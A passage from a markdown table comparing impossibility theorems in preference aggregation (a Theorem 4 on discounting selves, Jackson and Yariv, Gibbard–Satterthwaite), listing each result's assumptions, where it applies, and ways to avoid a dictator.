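| Theorem 4 in *Consistent Aggregation* | Expected utility, consistent plans, fixed weights, different discount factors | Not in the objectives of Carroll and colleagues, which don't discount; possibly in real lives | Weights that depend on history avoid it, but the designer must choose the starting weights |
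| Jackson and Yariv | Different discount factors, a shared stream of consumption, respect for unanimity, consistency over time | Only if the selves differ in patience | Changing weights avoid a dictator, as does the rule in *Monotone additive statistics* for selves who differ only in patience |
| Gibbard and Satterthwaite | At least three outcomes, any preferences, no use of chance | Largely, if a system relies on reports that people can slant | Rules without a dictator are open to misreporting, which may help any self |
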